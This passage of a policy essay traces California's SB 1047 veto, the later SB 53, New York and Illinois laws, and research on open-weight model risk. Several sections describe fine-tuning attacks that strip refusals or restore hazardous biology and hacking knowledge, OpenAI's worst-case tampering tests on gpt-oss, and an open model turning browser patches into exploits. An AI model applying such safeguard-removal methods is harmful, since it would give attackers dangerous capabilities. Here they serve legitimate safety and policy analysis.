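So Mozilla had found a real weakness, which the August amendments had made slightly worse. Its claim that the provision would "likely harm" start-ups, small businesses and researchers who use open-source AI is less convincing. The two cost floors would have kept small projects outside the law however low the agency set the computing thresholds, so any harm would have been indirect, as in the joint letter's argument.

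After the veto, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer that had done proper safety tests could be liable if somebody else modified its model and caused harm. He said this would make anyone who creates anything responsible for "the whole chain of innovation". Other opponents had made this liability argument all summer, but the joint letter had mostly avoided it. The argument overstates what the enrolled bill would have done. The bill applied only to developers of very expensive models, and proper testing would have counted strongly in a developer's favour, though a court could still have found a violation.

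### The veto

Newsom discussed the bill publicly on 17 September at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. He was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and about California losing its lead, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). In the same talk, he singled out the open-source community as one that might feel this effect, though Bloomberg's report doesn't mention that remark. He also said he felt a "deep sense of responsibility" to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

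The joint letter was one of several possible sources of Newsom's worry about open source. Meta had been making the same argument, and *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto, had already warned him that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message, Newsom (2024), does not mention open source, model weights or the three groups. It gives three main reasons:

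- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

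Newsom's first reason was almost the opposite of Mozilla's fear that the law would come to cover too many models. He complained that it would leave some out, and he had a point. Because of the $100 million floor, the agency could have lowered the computing threshold every year without ever reaching a cheap model built for, say, designing viruses. But that floor was also the main protection for small developers, so fixing the problem Newsom described could have made the bill worse for many of the people the three groups were trying to defend.

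Newsom's second reason is weaker. The bill's duties applied however a model was used, but they concerned only catastrophic harms. A company that had already met them would have had little extra to do before using the same model in a customer-service chatbot. But a law focused on how people use AI would probably put more responsibility on those who deploy a model and less on those who publish its weights. That is fairly close to the groups' request for duties that reflect each party's ability to prevent harm, although Newsom did not make the connection.

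On the third reason, Newsom did not say in his veto message what analysis would have been enough. The yearly threshold updates were at least an attempt to keep up with the evidence.

Newsom came closest to the open-source argument when he raised a general concern for innovation. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Opponents still celebrated the veto as a victory for open source. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter in the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, credited Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, among others. Roll Call listed Mozilla among the critics who had urged Newsom to act. Newsom did not give the open-source argument as a reason for the veto, and there is no public evidence that the August letter changed his mind.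 The opponents' lobbying may well have influenced him, though, and his remark at Dreamforce suggests that he had heard the argument.

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He also asked a group of experts to help design new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led the group.

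The legislature did not override the veto. An override required two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, and the bill had received 48 votes in the Assembly.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of large corporations. He said it left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments were unenforceable. He found it contradictory that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also complained that Newsom's office had not raised these points while there was still time to change the bill. Wiener did not mention open source either. He said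 he looked forward to working with the Governor's expert group in the next year's legislative session.

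## What do later laws and research show about the letter's claims?

In 2025 Wiener introduced a less demanding bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The three groups had argued that a law for the largest models could suit open-weight developers better than SB 1047 did, and SB 53 offers the first real evidence on whether they were right. Research and release data from 2025 and 2026 also bear on their claims that no developer could responsibly vouch for modified copies of its model and that start-ups and universities would soon pass the computing threshold.

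### SB 53 and published weights

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but drops the cost floor. The law defines anyone who trains a model above the threshold as a "frontier developer", and as a "large" one if their annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, when they deploy it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, update it every year and send the state their risk assessments, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explained.

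The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. It neither exempts open-weight developers nor gives them extra duties.

SB 53 omits most of what the letter's signers had feared in SB 1047. The legislature left out the full-shutdown requirement, the duties that applied before training and the outside audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that the law also imposes no liability for what other people do downstream.

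A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model is outside the law unless it uses more than 10^26 FLOP itself. The original developer has no express duty to test or trace other people's versions. Modified copies may still matter indirectly, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that deploying a model will materially contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, and deploying includes giving others the model to modify. A large developer that published weights and never considered fine-tuning in its framework would struggle to defend the omission. The law lets the developer decide how much testing is enough.

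The framework is also enforceable, since a large developer that breaks it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore has an enforceable release condition only if it writes one into its framework, such as a promise not to publish the weights of a model that fails a certain test. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This is much closer to what the three groups wanted than the signed forecasts in SB 1047.

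Legislators also addressed the complaint about a state office's "broad latitude". In September 2025 they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered, and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The groups had hoped the threshold would rise once large models had proved harmless, but raising it now requires another law.

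The groups were right that California could regulate frontier models with much less trouble for open-weight developers. It's harder to say that SB 53 is fitted to open models, because it requires less of everyone. The groups had also proposed spreading duties more widely, but SB 53 gives none to people who only modify or deploy a model. A defender of SB 1047 could fairly reply that the new law avoids the conflict with open weights because it is not designed to stop a dangerous release. Under SB 53, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could publish the weights of a very capable model without having written a safety framework.

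New York and Illinois have followed the same general approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. They will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline may do little for open weights, since a developer might learn from the news what someone has done with a downloaded copy. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, an idea revived from SB 1047, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can examine how a company tested a model before release, but has no better access to downloaded copies than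 the company does.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face do not seem to have taken a joint position on any of the three laws. EleutherAI has contributed more to the technical side of the argument, as has Hugging Face to a lesser extent.

### Can a developer vouch for modified copies?

A year after the letter, EleutherAI worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on the problem of modified copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started from a weakness in the usual safeguards. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions generally still holds the knowledge, and a little further training can make it accessible again. A model that never learned the material should be harder to make dangerous.

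They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same architecture but different training data. A first filter, which took little computation, searched for keywords associated with hazardous biology and left about 92 percent of the main training documents unflagged. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then identified which flagged documents were a concern. The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The two-stage filter needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

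O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent on the standard test, so they removed questions that other models could guess. On the harder version, in which a model doesn't see the list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects.

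The team then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after the main training. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid those methods, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

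This is an impressive result, but the test used far less fine-tuning than SB 1047 would have covered. The 300 million tokens were about one part in 1,800 of the original training data. SB 1047's July limit for outside fine-tuning was roughly 540 times that share, at 30 percent of the original computing power for a model right at the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more for little extra money. They think good data may be the real obstacle, because the research dataset they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

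The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the safeguards tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. Filtering appears to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. The models were small and deliberately uncompetitive, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a frontier model.

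OpenAI tried to measure the danger before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to refuse almost no requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used specialist datasets and web browsing for biology, and 264 contest puzzles for hacking.

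They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

- In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and lost on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.
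- In hacking, it never did better than o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level, and OpenAI published the weights.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what a capable outsider could turn it into and reached a usable answer, which is a counterexample to the letter's broader claim. However, the company was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get further. They did not modify the rival open models in the same way, which makes their finding that gpt-oss added little to existing risks more cautious than it looks. But the conclusion depended on the model not being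 very dangerous to begin with, rather than on any safeguard that would survive tampering. OpenAI had roughly halved the data in several biology datasets, and this had no clear effect on what the model could do.

As far as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) could tell, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model for which anyone has reported such tests before release. Their paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, whose co-authors include Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, lists 16 unsolved problems and concludes that the standard protections for closed models give no "reliable assurances" for open ones. It says that with enough data and fine-tuning, someone can undo the safeguards of any model. This closely resembles the 2024 letter's argument, but the paper treats it as a reason for developers to do more testing of modified versions.

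Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) took a similar view in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They identified a key gap in the evidence on how well tamper-resistant safeguards work in practice, and said developers should not release open-weight models without assessing the risks, including those from fine-tuning. They also found it unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes, the question the three groups had raised and SB 53 did not address. The Mozilla Foundation and Hugging Face were among the reviewers, though this doesn't mean they endorsed the conclusions.

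The groups were therefore right that no developer can guarantee how modified copies will behave. But SB 1047 never required a guarantee, and OpenAI's tests suggest that a developer can give decent assurance if its model is well below the danger level. If the model is close to that level, the developer probably can't give such assurance with present methods, and SB 1047 would have required it to keep the weights private. Supporters considered this restriction the purpose of the bill, though opponents thought it would do harm.

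### Who has passed the threshold?

Grok 3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025, was the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would pass that threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. An exact current count isn't possible because many companies do not disclose how much computing they use. The table combines Epoch's estimates with a rough calculation for Inkling, an open-weight model from July 2026.

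| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5 x 10^26 FLOP | No |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP | Promised |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 x 10^26 FLOP (speculative) | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | About 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

Musk said in February 2026 that xAI would open-source Grok 3, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). If xAI kept that promise, an open-weight model has passed SB 1047's original computing threshold. xAI was a young company when it trained Grok 3, but it used about 200,000 specialised processors, which made it unlike the start-ups the three groups were worried about.

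Smaller developers are still well below the thresholds. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, makes a model called Inkling. It uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to Willison (2026), in *Inkling*. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its main training used about a ninth of the computing threshold. VentureBeat reported that Arcee, a company of 30 people, committed nearly half the money it had raised to an open model in early 2026. That was $20 million, a fifth of SB 1047's $100 million minimum.

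Academic and non-profit groups are further from the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The largest model in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family has 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 (2025) presented it as the strongest fully open reasoning model. By the same rule of thumb, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than eleven times as many as Inkling used.

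More than two years after the letter, the prediction that start-ups and universities would soon pass the threshold looks wrong, at least for the small organisations the groups had in mind. Their request for regular updates to the threshold looks better supported, since Epoch AI expected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. It concluded that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

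### Releases and misuse since the veto

Nobody can measure whether SB 1047 would have led large developers to stop publishing weights, as the groups feared, because Newsom vetoed the bill. Its duties would have applied in 2026.

Companies have kept releasing open-weight models since SB 53 came into force in January. In October, the French company Mistral published the weights of a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese open models. Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). According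 to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January.

These releases show that SB 53 has not driven developers away from open weights. They are much weaker evidence about the effect SB 1047 would have had, because it was stricter. Some of the new models may also have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, in which case SB 1047 would not have applied to them. The releases do support the groups' view of what was at stake. Cheap models only a few months behind the frontier are valuable to small companies, and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue told VentureBeat that start-ups might lead American open-source AI.

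The same models are useful to criminals. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). It said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The resold access also suggests that attackers can use a model even when its weights are private.

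Some of the clearest evidence of harm from modified open models concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. SB 1047 did not cover this kind of harm.

A finding from October comes closer to the dangers Wiener had in mind. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Mozilla's own browser, Firefox, into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox is open source, so its fixes can become public before they reach users, and the model could work from them. A closed model of similar ability could presumably have done the same, so the finding is a stronger argument for shipping fixes quickly than for keeping GLM 5.3's weights private.
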